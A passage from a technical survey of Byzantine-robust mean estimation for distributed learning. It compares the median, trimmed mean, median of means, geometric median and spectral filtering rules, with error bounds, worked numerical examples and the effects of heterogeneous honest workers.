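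Zhao and Wan also propose a method that skips the list. The server repeatedly removes reports that contribute to suspiciously large variation in some directions, and it then splits the problem. Where the remaining reports still vary too much, it uses the clean data, and in all other directions it uses the average of the remaining reports. In the 2026 version, under the same title, Liu, Huang and colleagues bound the error by a constant times

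(σ/√h) · (1/√N + 1/√n),

where N is the number of clean samples. This holds when the adversary picks its victims at random and there are at least on the order of d/h workers. If it picks them by their reports, the term 1/√n becomes 1/√(hn). Liu and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match these up to constants, so no other method can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions.

For a single number, this guarantee is worse than ignoring the workers and averaging the N clean samples, which gives an error of about σ/√N. The method helps only in high dimension, where the error of the clean average grows to σ√(d/N). With 10,000 coordinates, σ = 1 and 100 clean samples, the clean average has a total error of about 10. If 25% of the workers are honest and each worker has 100 samples, the theorem's bound, including constants, is about 3.3 with an unlimited number of workers. The theorem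 also requires the clean data to cover more than 8/h directions (32 here), so it doesn't apply to problems with only a few coordinates.

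## How accurate is the estimate, and what does robustness cost?

When most workers are honest, the server needs no clean data of its own. It can take the median or the trimmed mean of the worker averages, and the question is how close the result comes to μ. Yin and colleagues proved that the median's error is of order

σ · (α/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n),

and that the trimmed mean achieves the same rate without the last term. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

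With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, 400 samples per worker and σ = 1, an honest worker's report has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the three terms are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.0025.

### Where the three terms come from

The proof counts the reports on each side of μ. With perfectly normal reports and an unlimited number of honest workers, exactly half of the reports would lie below μ, and the median would be μ. Three things disturb this even split.

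- Corrupted workers can change the share of reports below any point by at most α.
- A limited number of honest workers never splits exactly evenly. With 90 of them, the share below μ has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and in general it is of order 1/√m.
- Honest reports are averages of n samples, so they are only approximately normal. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the resulting error in the share to 0.4748γ/√n. Here γ is the absolute skewness, the expected value of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³. It is about 1.6 for normal samples and 2.4 for exponential ones.

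The server's error is the distance the median has to move to make up for the lost votes. Near the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n, a lopsidedness of one percentage point costs about 0.025 standard deviations. Farther out there are fewer reports to pass, so each lost vote costs more. The full statement is that, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2t),

|median − μ| ≤ C · (σ/√n) · [α + √(t/(m(1 − α))) + 0.4748γ/√n].

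Multiplying out the bracket gives the three terms of the rate. The bound holds only if the bracket is at most 1/2 − ε for some positive ε. The constant C is about 4 when ε is 1/6 and grows without limit as ε goes to zero.

In the example, a probability of 95% requires t = 2.19. The bracket is then 0.100 + 0.156 + 0.038 = 0.294 for normal samples, C is 3.5, and the guaranteed error is 0.052. A single honest report stays within 0.098 of μ with the same probability, so the guarantee for all 100 workers is only about twice as tight. A direct calculation for normal samples gives an error below about 0.018 with 95% probability, even under the worst attack. The guarantee improves with more workers and less corruption. With 10,000 workers, 10,000 samples each and 1% corrupted, the guaranteed error is about 0.08 standard deviations of a single report.

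The margin condition is stricter than the breakdown point. With 100 workers and 400 normal samples each, the 95% guarantee covers at most 28 corrupted workers, although the median doesn't break down until 50 are corrupted. With ten workers, the guarantee covers none, because chance alone can split ten honest votes too unevenly. For exponential samples, the bound applies only if each worker has at least six, however many workers there are. These limits come from the proof, and the median itself stays bounded in all these cases.

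### What no server can avoid

Yin and colleagues also proved that, for normal samples, the server's error is at least of order σ · (α/√n + 1/√(mn)) with a fixed positive probability, whatever method it uses. In their proof, each worker is corrupted independently with probability α.

The term 1/√(mn) is the usual statistical limit, because even mn honest samples determine a mean only to about σ/√(mn). The term α/√n comes from two situations that the server can't tell apart. In both, the honest reports follow a normal curve of the same width, but the curve is centred at μ₁ in one and at μ₂ in the other. If the mean is μ₁, corrupted workers can fill in the difference where the μ₂ curve is higher, so that the combined reports follow the higher of the two curves everywhere. If the mean is μ₂, they can fill in the opposite side and produce the same combined shape. The server receives reports from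 the same distribution in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong by at least half the distance between μ₁ and μ₂ in one of them.

The corrupted workers can make reports from two normal curves with different centres look the same if the area they have to fill is at most α/(1 − α) of the area under one curve. With 10% corrupted, that limit is one ninth, so the two centres can be 0.28 standard deviations apart. The unavoidable error is therefore 0.14 standard deviations of a report, or 0.007 in the example. This equals the median's maximum bias for normal reports. Huber had shown that this bias is the smallest possible for estimators that shift along with their data, and the two-curve argument covers every algorithm.

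Having workers send all n samples instead of their average doesn't help either. The proof covers this case because it compares workers' complete sets of samples, and a corrupted worker can invent a complete set as easily as an average. For normal samples with a known σ, the raw data contain no more information about the mean than the average does.

### The price when everyone is honest

The plain average of 40,000 honest samples has a standard error of 0.005. The median of the 100 worker averages has a standard error of about 0.0063, because its variance is π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as large when the reports are normal.

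The influence function explains this factor. With many workers, an estimator's error is approximately the average of the influences of all the reports. Under the mean, a report's influence is its signed distance from μ, so the average has variance σ²/n. Under the median, each report's influence is about +1.25 or −1.25 standard deviations, which makes the variance about 1.57 times as large. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, and a server that uses it needs about 157 honest workers to match the precision of a mean over 100.

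With ten corrupted workers, the median has a worst-case bias of 0.007 and a random error of about 0.0066. Together they give a root mean squared error of 0.0096, about twice that of the average over clean data.

*Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) recovers most of the lost precision by using more of the sorted list than its middle. In a symmetric distribution, the point with 20% of the reports below it and the point with 80% below it are equally far from μ, so their midpoint also estimates μ. Averaging several such pairs directly would be risky, because if the pairs extend to the lowest and highest sevenths of the list, corrupted workers can ruin the result once they make up more than a seventh of all workers.

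Their method instead starts from the median and applies a limited correction. The server sets K thresholds around the median, at the points below which a normal distribution would have shares 1/(K + 1), 2/(K + 1) and so on. It counts the reports below each threshold and shifts the estimate according to how far the counts differ from those expected. Each report affects only the counts, so no single worker can cause a large shift. The efficiency is above 90% with five thresholds and approaches 3/π, about 95.5%, as K grows. The method still tolerates any corrupted fraction below one half. It needs an estimate of σ, which the server computes from its own batch of data.

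This precision has a price too. The table applies the large-sample formulas for normal reports to the example.

| Rule | Standard error, all workers honest | Largest bias, 10 of 100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0050 | Unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.0051 | 0.0107 |
| Median with correction, many thresholds | 0.0051 | 0.0096 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% from each end | 0.0055 | 0.0077 |
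| Median | 0.0063 | 0.0070 |

Rules lower in the table are less precise on clean data but harder to bias. If corruption is likely to be rare, one of the robust rules higher in the table is the better choice. If 10% of workers are likely to collude, the median is better because its small bias makes up for its extra noise.

### A median of skewed data is not the mean

The 1/n term does not depend on corruption. For example, waiting times between random events follow an exponential distribution, in which many values are small and a few are large. If the mean is 1, half of the values lie below ln 2 ≈ 0.693. When each worker sends a single sample, the median of the reports therefore converges to 0.693 instead of 1 as the number of workers grows.

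An attack can improve this estimate. If 10% of the workers send enormous values, the median of single samples rises from 0.69 to 0.81, closer to the true mean. If they send zeros, it falls to 0.59.

The gap shrinks when each worker averages several samples first, since averages are less skewed than individual samples. The sum of n exponential samples follows a gamma distribution with shape n. *On the median of the beta distribution* (2026) gives this distribution's median exactly for n = 1 and n = 2. Lyon (2026) notes in *Analytic and optimized approximations to the median of the gamma distribution* that the median approaches n − 1/3 for larger n. Dividing by n gives a median of about 1 − 1/(3n) for the worker averages. *A simple improvement on Kerman's approximation to the median* (2026) includes the next correction, which is below 0.0002 for the average of ten samples.

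| Samples per worker | Median of the reports, unlimited workers | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.0033 |
| 400 | 0.999 | 0.0008 |

The gap falls as 1/n because a report's standard deviation and skewness each fall as 1/√n. For other distributions, the gap is approximately the distribution's skewness times σ/(6n). Skewness here has its usual meaning, in which positive and negative deviations cancel, and it is 2 for the exponential distribution and 0 for any symmetric one. The published bound uses the absolute skewness, which is never less than 1, so it includes a 1/n term even for normal data, where the real gap is zero.

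How much the gap matters depends on the number of workers, m, relative to the number of samples per worker, n. With 100 workers and 400 exponential samples each, the gap is 0.0008, far below the median's random error of 0.0063. With 10,000 phones and ten samples each, it is 0.033, about eight times the random error of 0.004. For exponential data, the gap exceeds the random error when m is more than about 14 times n. This is why Yin and colleagues call the median's rate optimal only when n is at least of the order of m.

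The trimmed mean also has a gap, but a smaller one. If the server drops 10% of single exponential samples from each end, the rest average 0.83. The gap shrinks as the server trims less. If it trims a share β from each end, the gap adds only a term of order β/n to the theorem's bound. This doesn't affect the rate, because the bound already contains a larger term of order β/√n.

### Median, trimmed mean or groups

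Chen and colleagues proposed a third rule in 2017, a version of the median of means. The server divides the workers into k groups, averages the reports in each group and takes the median of the group averages. For vectors, it uses the geometric median, a generalisation of the median. With one group this is the plain average, and with m groups it is the median of all reports.

| | Median | Trimmed mean | Median of group averages |
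|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the error, for σ = 1 | α/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n | β/√n + 1/√(mn), with β at least α | √α/√n + 1/√(mn) |
| Assumption about the samples | Bounded absolute skewness | Tails that fall at least exponentially fast | Tails that fall at least exponentially fast |
| Must the server have a limit on b? | No | Yes | Yes |

The trimmed mean needs light tails because of how its proof works. Let E be the error of the average over honest workers and M the largest distance of any honest report from μ. The server starts, in effect, with the sum of all honest reports. Trimming removes at most 2βm of these, and at most αm false reports survive, each no farther from μ than M. The error is therefore at most

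(E + 3βM) / (1 − 2β).

This bound is useful only if M is small. In a heavy-tailed population, an honest report may be very far from μ, but the proof for the median does not depend on the distance of the farthest report. In the example, with 10% trimmed, the formula gives about 0.06, while the largest bias is 0.011.

Grouping has a worse rate because one corrupted worker spoils a whole group. To keep a majority of groups clean, k must be more than 2b. With ten corrupted workers and 25 groups of four, up to ten groups, or 40%, are spoiled. A group average has a standard deviation of 0.025, and at 40% corruption the median's maximum bias is 0.97 standard deviations, so the group method can be off by 0.024. The median of all 100 reports can be off by only 0.007. If k stays just above 2b, nearly half of the groups may be spoiled however small α is, and the error is proportional to the spread of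 a group average, which is of order √α · σ/√n. This calculation shows that the loss is real when each corrupted worker lands in a different group, although Chen and colleagues suggest that their trade-off between accuracy and tolerance might be an artifact of the proof.

Grouping can still beat the median on skewed data, because a group average is less skewed than a single report. Suppose 10,000 phones hold ten exponential samples each and 50 phones are corrupted. The table gives the largest systematic error of each rule when the corrupted phones push the estimate in the worse direction.

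| Rule | Largest systematic error |
|---|---|
| Median of all 10,000 reports | 0.035 |
| Median of 1,000 group averages | 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean, 50 reports from each end | 0.006 |

Nearly all of the median's error here comes from the gap between the median and the mean of skewed data. The trimmed mean does best, but the server has to know that at most 50 phones are corrupted.

In experiments, the median and the trimmed mean often perform alike. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) reports similar errors for the two rules in fitting a classification model, with either 10% or 20% of the workers corrupted. In the image-recognition tests of Yin and colleagues, each rule performed better once.

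### Guessing the number of corrupted workers

The trimmed mean requires the server to guess how many workers are corrupted. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyzed the effect of a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Let g be the number of corrupted workers the rule is built to tolerate and b the actual number. If g is less than b, the error can be arbitrarily large.

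Too large a guess costs accuracy. The paper compares the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average with the variance of the honest reports. For every rule that tolerates g corrupted workers, the ratio of these two can be as large as

g / (m − b − g).

To see why, suppose g of the m reports are 1 and the others are 0. The g workers that sent 1 could all be corrupted. The honest reports would then all be 0 and have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. But those g workers could instead be honest, with the b corrupted workers among those that sent 0. The honest average is then p = g/(m − b), and the variance of the honest reports is p(1 − p). Since the rule still returns 0, its squared error is p². Dividing this by the variance gives p/(1 − p), which equals the expression above.

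With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, a correct guess of g = 10 gives a worst-case error of at least 0.35 standard deviations of the honest reports. This lower bound rises to 0.62 with g = 25 and 0.89 with g = 40. The paper also constructs a rule whose ratio is at most 84 times the limit, so the limit has the right order, though 84 is large.

The median does not avoid the problem, even though it has no setting to choose, because using it always amounts to making the largest possible guess. With 100 workers, all honest, its ratio is 49/51, the same as for a trimmed mean that drops 49 reports from each end.

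These are worst cases over all possible lists of honest reports. Results are much better when the reports are normally distributed. Trimming 25% instead of 10% then raised the standard error on clean data by only about 6% and reduced the largest bias. Simulations in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) also suggest that the assumed corruption level often matters little. With 20% of the data corrupted, most of the methods, including a trimmed mean, performed almost identically for assumed levels from 1% to 46%. This can't be true for every attack, because a rule that trims 1% can't limit the error when 20% of workers send enormous numbers.

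If the server knows σ, it can avoid guessing the corruption level. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) let the server run the same method several times with different assumed levels. Each run produces an estimate and a guaranteed error, which is valid if the assumed level is at least the true one. Suppose the results are as follows.

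| Assumed corruption | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 to 13.5 |
| 10% | 11 | 2 | 9 to 13 |
| 5% | 30 | 1 | 29 to 31 |

The server starts with the highest level and moves down the list as long as all the intervals so far share a point. The first three overlap between 9 and 13, but the fourth contains no point in that range, so the assumption of 5% must be wrong. The server returns any point between 9 and 13. If the true level is 10%, the error is at most 4, twice what the server could guarantee if it knew the level. Jain and colleagues prove that no method of combining the runs can improve on this factor of two in general. For vectors, where finding a common point can be hard, a simpler version that only compares distances between the estimates achieves a factor of three.

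The intervals depend on σ, and the method fails if the server has neither σ nor α. Suppose each worker sends one sample, and 90% of the reports are 0 and 10% are 21. The honest workers might all have the value 0 and the other 10% might be corrupted, in which case the mean is 0. Or all the workers might be honest, in which case the mean is 2.1. The ideal error guarantee, of order σ√α, is zero in both cases, because σ is zero in the first and α is zero in the second. No single estimate can meet it in both, since the reports are identical but the means differ. The list of zeros and ones relies on the same ambiguity, because without σ a rule can't distinguish a small false cluster from part of an unusually spread-out honest population.

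## What changes when the mean has many coordinates?

When each report is a list of d numbers, the server can apply a one-dimensional rule to each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median is the median of all the first coordinates, followed by the median of all the second coordinates, and so on. Suppose that the coordinates of an honest report are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation s = σ/√n. If 10% of the workers are corrupted, they can bias the median of one coordinate by up to 0.14s. Every corrupted worker sends a value for every coordinate, so the same workers can bias all d medians at once. The straight-line distance between the estimate and μ is then

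√(0.14² + 0.14² + … + 0.14²) · s = 0.14√d · s.

The table compares this error with two other distances, all in units of s.

| Coordinates d | Typical distance of one honest report from μ | Typical error of the average of 100,000 honest reports | Coordinate-wise median, 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 140 |

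If each corrupted worker sends μ + s in every one of 10,000 coordinates, each median moves by 0.14s. No single coordinate looks unusual, and the whole report is 100s from μ, about as far as an honest one. To keep the total error at 0.14s, the corrupted share would have to be about 0.1% instead of 10%.

The total error matters when the coordinates describe one thing together, such as the direction in which to change a model. If they are 10,000 unrelated measurements, the error in each one matters instead, and that is still at most 0.14s.

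Every rule has some unavoidable error, but that error doesn't grow with d. The argument with two normal curves, which gave a limit of 0.14s for one number, also works for vectors, because two normal distributions with centres equally far apart are as hard to distinguish in 10,000 dimensions as in one. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a method whose error is of order α in any dimension, so the coordinate-wise median's factor of √d is avoidable.

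Even when all workers are honest, the coordinate-wise median can also lie outside the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0). Its coordinates add up to 0, while those of every weighted average of the reports add up to 1. If the coordinates were the shares of a population in three categories, the estimated shares would all be zero. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If one axis pointed along (1, 1, 1), all three reports would have the same value on it, and the median would keep that value.

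### The geometric median

The geometric median doesn't depend on the axes. It is the point t with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the reports:

‖x₁ − t‖ + ‖x₂ − t‖ + … + ‖xₘ − t‖.

In one dimension this is the sum of absolute distances, and its minimum is the ordinary median. In more dimensions, each report pulls t towards itself with the vector

(xᵢ − t) / ‖xᵢ − t‖,

which always has length 1. This is the vector version of a sign, since it keeps the direction of the report and discards the distance. Seen from the origin, the reports (3, 4) and (300, 400) both pull with (0.6, 0.8). The estimate settles where the pulls cancel. For the three reports above, that is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as their average.

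Because each report's pull is limited, the geometric median, like the ordinary median, has a breakdown point of one half. At an estimate far from the honest reports, their pulls all point back in nearly the same direction, so a corrupted minority can't outweigh them.

Near μ, however, the honest pulls are much less effective. With 10,000 coordinates, an honest report is about 100s from μ, mostly in directions that have nothing to do with the attack. If the estimate moves a distance ts in some direction, an average honest report pulls it back along that direction with a strength of only about t/100. The corrupted workers can all pull the same way with strength 1. With 10% corrupted, the pulls balance when 0.9 × t/100 is about 0.1, so t is about 11. For any α below one half and a large d, the same calculation gives a largest error of about

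α√d / √(1 − 2α) · s.

So in this example the geometric median can be off by 11s, and the coordinate-wise median by 14s. *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) bounds the error by 2√d/(1 − 2α) · s when there are many workers. This bound also grows with √d and becomes infinite when α reaches one half. It is loose for small α, and here it allows an error of 250s.

### Looking for a conspiracy

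A third way to extend the median is to use every direction, not just the axes. Projecting all reports onto a line gives one number per worker, and the median of these numbers is close to the projection of μ. The server then looks for a point whose projection onto every line is close to the median there. This is the idea behind the Tukey median, and it leads to the error of order α that Diakonikolas and Kane describe. But their method checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with d, and computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. In one dimension an estimator can be both robust and fast to compute, as *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) points out, but in many dimensions every classical estimator lacked one of these properties.

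The first efficient methods without the √d factor came in 2016, from Lai, Rao and Vempala and from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues. They work because the server doesn't have to find every false report. If the corrupted workers send reports at a distance of 100s from μ in random directions, the server can't distinguish them from honest ones, but their errors mostly cancel in the average. The corrupted workers do serious harm only if their reports push in a common direction, and then the server can detect the extra variation along that direction.

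Suppose that a corrupted fraction α moves the average by δ along some direction. The corrupted reports must then be about δ/α from μ along it, which adds about

α · (δ/α)² = δ²/α

to the variance in that direction. When 10% of the workers send μ + s in every coordinate, the average moves by 10s along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together. The variance along the diagonal is then about 900s² instead of s², although the variance of each single coordinate is still about s².

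The spectral filter uses this to remove reports in four steps.

1. The server discards reports that are absurdly far from the coordinate-wise median.
2. It computes the average of the remaining reports and the direction in which they vary most. This direction is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest reports would produce, the server returns the average.
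4. Otherwise, it projects the reports onto that direction, removes or down-weights those that lie far out, and goes back to step 2.

In the example, the honest reports lie within a few s of μ along the diagonal, and the false ones lie 100s away. The average is 10s from μ, so the honest reports are about 10s from the average and the false ones about 90s. One common version of the filter always removes the farthest report and removes each of the others with probability proportional to its distance from the average. The first round removes all the false reports and about 11% of the honest ones. Losing those honest reports moves the average by only about 0.01s, because the filter picks them almost at random.

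The corrupted workers could instead split into ten equal groups that push in ten perpendicular directions. Each group moves the average by 1s, for a combined shift of 3.2s, and adds about 99s² to the variance in its direction. The filter finds these directions over several rounds, so it must recompute the direction of largest variance each round.

The coordinate-wise median limits the error along each of the d axes, but many small errors along the axes can add up to a large one along the diagonal. The filter avoids the resulting factor of √d because it checks the variance in every direction, including the direction of the total error. Suppose it accepts any variance up to 1.5s². If the corrupted 10% of workers all send the same report, that report can be at most 2.6s from the honest average, so it shifts the overall average by at most 0.26s, regardless of d.

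### What the filter assumes and costs

The server has to know how much honest reports vary. If it knows their covariance, it can rescale the reports so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error is then of order α√ln(1/α) for distributions with tails as light as the normal. If the server knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is of order √α. No method can achieve a smaller order of error under the same assumptions, because an adversary can remove the honest reports in one tail.

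An upper limit on the variance is less useful when the reports are much more spread out in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is s in most directions but 30s in one. If the filter accepts a variance of 900s² everywhere, corrupted workers can shift the mean by about √(0.1 × 900s²) ≈ 9.5s in any direction without being detected, which is nearly as large as the error of the medians. The server could first estimate the covariance robustly, but for normal data the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of d²/α² reports to do so, which is ten billion in the example.

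The table summarises the choices, leaving out constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Error due to corruption, in units of s | With α = 10%, d = 10,000 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | α√d | 10 | md |
| Geometric median | α√d | 10 | md |
| Medians along all directions | α | 0.1 | Exponential in d |
| Spectral filter, known covariance | α√ln(1/α) | 0.15 | Up to md² |
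| Spectral filter, limit on the variance | √α | 0.32 | Up to md² |

The filter's running time comes from step 2. The server can find the widest direction with a few passes over the m × d numbers, without computing the covariance matrix. But the original filter may need about d rounds (*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, 2018), so the total time can be of order md².

### Filtering the reports of workers

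Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Machine Learning in High Dimensions*, apply a filter to the gradients that workers send during training. The filter gives every worker a weight and lowers it in each round according to how far the worker's report lies from the others in the suspicious directions. It drops a worker when the weight falls to one half. When each report averages n samples, a fraction α of corrupted workers causes an error of order σ√(α/n). If b of the m workers are corrupted and there are N = mn samples in total, this equals σ√(b/N).

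Their final error, again for σ = 1, is of order

√(b/N) + √(d/N).

The second term is the error that remains when every worker is honest, so corruption doesn't change the order of the error as long as there are no more corrupted workers than coordinates. The geometric median of group averages, proposed by Chen and colleagues, has a guarantee of √(db/N). Suppose a million phones hold ten samples each, 1,000 phones are corrupted and the model has 1,000 parameters. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is then about 0.02 for the filter and 0.32 for the geometric median. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the same rate for filtering.

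Both results assume that at most a quarter of the workers are corrupted, and Su and Xu also assume that the server knows an upper limit on b. Their theorem requires N to be at least of order d², because the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might reach. If the gradients have lighter tails, order d is enough.

The median can be the better choice when there are few coordinates. Its error is of order α√d, which is smaller than the filter's √α when d is below 1/α. If 1% of workers are corrupted, that means fewer than about 100 coordinates.

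The filter also loses some of its advantage when there are few workers, because the sample variance of a small number of honest reports is always inflated in some direction. With 10,000 coordinates and 100 honest workers, the largest sample variance in any direction is typically about 121s², even though the true variance is s² in every direction. The guarantee that Su and Xu use depends on this larger figure. With 10% corruption, the error it allows from corruption is of order 11s × √0.1, or about 3.5s, instead of 0.32s. That is still smaller than the error of about 10s in the average of the 100 honest reports.

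### A filter fast enough for large models

Many neural networks have more than a billion parameters, and a covariance matrix for one would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) makes filtering practical at a larger scale with a method called RandEigen. The server multiplies every report by the same random matrix, which compresses a report with d coordinates to about 100 ln d numbers and roughly preserves the distances between reports. A report with 134 million coordinates shrinks to about 1,900 numbers. The server searches for the direction in which the compressed reports vary most, decides which workers to drop, and averages the full reports of the others. It doesn't need to know the variance of the honest reports because it stops filtering when the largest variance hardly changes from one round of filtering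 to the next. It also stops if it has dropped a fraction 5α of the reports.

Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first method to combine an error bound that doesn't depend on d with a running time nearly proportional to md. The 2018 paper on nearly-linear time had already described a robust estimator with that running time.

The main tests of RandEigen trained a small image classifier with about 260,000 parameters, using 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted. RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per training step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for two earlier robust methods and less than 0.01 seconds for a plain average. The earlier methods reached even that speed only by splitting each report into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and filtering each block separately. On vectors small enough to filter whole, RandEigen was about 15 times faster than a full filter at 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times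 faster at about 9,000.

Splitting reports into blocks brings back part of the original problem, because corrupted workers can cause a small error in every block. With 260 blocks, the total error can be √260 ≈ 16 times the error in one block. An attack designed for such filters reduced the accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10%, no better than guessing. With RandEigen the accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 94.5% when no worker was corrupted. Without any attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and it kept working in tests with up to a third of the workers corrupted.

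RandEigen's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these experimental results. It covers only corrupted fractions α up to 1/12, and it bounds the expected error by √20 · (2/α + 2) standard deviations, which is 116 standard deviations at α = 1/12. The worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median exceeds that only when d is above about a million. The bound also grows as α shrinks, which can't reflect the method's real behaviour, so the case for RandEigen rests mostly on the experiments.

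Errors can add up in the same way when the coordinates arrive over time. In *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) study a server that receives readings from the same sensors in T rounds and must give an estimate after each one. If the server treats every round as a new problem, the corrupted sensors can bias each estimate by 0.14s, and the total error after 10,000 rounds is 14s. If it instead tracks which sensors have behaved suspiciously, it can keep the total error within a factor of order log T of the error of a server that sees all the data first.

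### One bit per coordinate

The dithered bits of Abdalla and Chen extend to vectors, with a separate dither and a separate range λⱼ for each coordinate. If the server averages the scaled bits, false ones cause an error of order

α√(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²),

which is α times the length of the vector of ranges. With 10,000 coordinates, λ = 13 for each and 5% corrupted workers, the shift can be 1.3 per coordinate and 130 in total.

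Abdalla and Chen get a better guarantee by applying a robust estimator by Depersin and Lecué to the vectors of scaled bits, one from each worker. This reduces the error due to corruption to the order of the largest λⱼ times √α, which is about 2.9 in the example, ignoring constants. The sampling error remains, and is about 1.3 with a million workers.

The proof assumes that the bits of different coordinates are uncorrelated, which holds if the coordinates of a sample are independent. If the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so do the bits, and their variance in that common direction can be much larger than λ², which makes corrupted workers harder to detect.

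Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a filter achieves an error of order α√ln(1/α) for independent bits that are not almost always +1 or almost always −1. Multiplied by λ = 13, this error would be about 1.1 instead of 2.9, again ignoring constants.

Abdalla and Chen simulate the plain average for dimensions d from 10 to 100, with 100d workers. In each run, 5% or 10% of the workers are corrupted and add 1 to every coordinate of their sample. Without corruption, the error would stay at about 0.2 for every d. With corruption, it grows with d. By direct calculation, the bias at 10% corruption is about 0.3 for ten coordinates and 0.9 for a hundred. They did not test the robust version because no efficient code exists for Depersin and Lecué's estimator, and they leave a practical version as an open problem.

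They also extend the scheme in which a small random group of workers first sends full numbers. For vectors, the server uses these numbers to place a narrow interval around the mean of each coordinate, and corrupted members of the group can push all the intervals off-center at once. In the earlier example with 5% corruption, this caused a bias of about 0.03. Over 10,000 coordinates, the bias grows to 3 in Euclidean distance, far more than the 0.3 or so that the false bits add once the intervals are narrow. The general form of Abdalla and Chen's theorem contains a term for this bias that grows with √d, but their simplified formula for light-tailed data leaves it out.

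## What if honest workers do not share the same mean?

When all honest workers sample from one population, more data per worker shrinks the influence of the corrupted ones, because the honest reports cluster around μ. This stops working when honest workers sample from populations with different means (called heterogeneity). For instance, phone users write in different languages, and hospitals treat different patients.

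Suppose five honest workers have true means 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The target is their average, 2, but their median is 0. The sign-based algorithm also settles on 0, because at any estimate between 0 and 10, four workers vote to lower it and only one votes to raise it. This error occurs even though no worker is corrupted, and more data doesn't remove it. When all workers sample from the same skewed distribution, the gap between the median and the mean shrinks as each worker averages more samples. Here, each worker's average converges to its own mean, so the gap remains. If the fifth worker's mean were 10,000, the average would be 2,000 and the median would still be 0.

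The rule that stops a corrupted worker from dragging the estimate away thus also stops an honest worker with unusual data from influencing it. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows this effect in a classifier of handwritten digits trained with 20 honest workers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the workers held different digits. The coordinate-wise median was 80.4% accurate, compared with 97.7% when every worker had the same mix of digits. The plain average was about 98.8% accurate in both cases. The paper reports that the model trained with the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

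### An unusual worker or a corrupted one?

A report far from all the others may come from an attacker or from an honest worker with rare data. The server should ignore the attacker's report and give weight to the honest worker's, but it cannot distinguish them by the reported number alone.

Suppose 100 workers report, ten of them corrupted, and the server knows that the honest workers' true means have a standard deviation of at most G = 1. Ninety workers send 0 and ten send 3.18. If the ten who sent 3.18 are corrupted, the honest mean is 0. If instead ten of those who sent 0 are corrupted, the honest values are eighty 0s and ten 3.18s, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 1. Both cases fit everything the server knows, so any estimate is wrong by at least about 0.18 in one of them.

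With a shared population and 10% corruption, the unavoidable error was 0.14σ/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. Here it is 0.18G, whatever the value of n. Karimireddy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. For any algorithm, there are honest workers whose gradients vary by at most G² around their average, but whose squared gradient at the final model is at least of order αG², however many gradients they compute.

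In the "mimic" attack of the same paper, corrupted workers exploit heterogeneity by all copying the reports of one honest worker, so no filter can separate them from it. Suppose 50 honest workers have the value −1 and 50 have +1, so their mean is 0. A single corrupted worker that copies a +1 gives that value a majority of 51, and the median becomes 1. In the digit experiments, five of 25 workers copied an honest one. When the honest workers held different digits, the coordinate-wise median reached 64.3% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9% and the plain average 92.7%. The average did best because copies of an honest report have ordinary sizes.

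### Measuring a rule against the honest spread

Since some error is unavoidable, researchers compare it with how much the honest reports differ. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule F (b, κ)-robust if, for every list of m reports and every group S of m − b of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₘ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the workers i in S),

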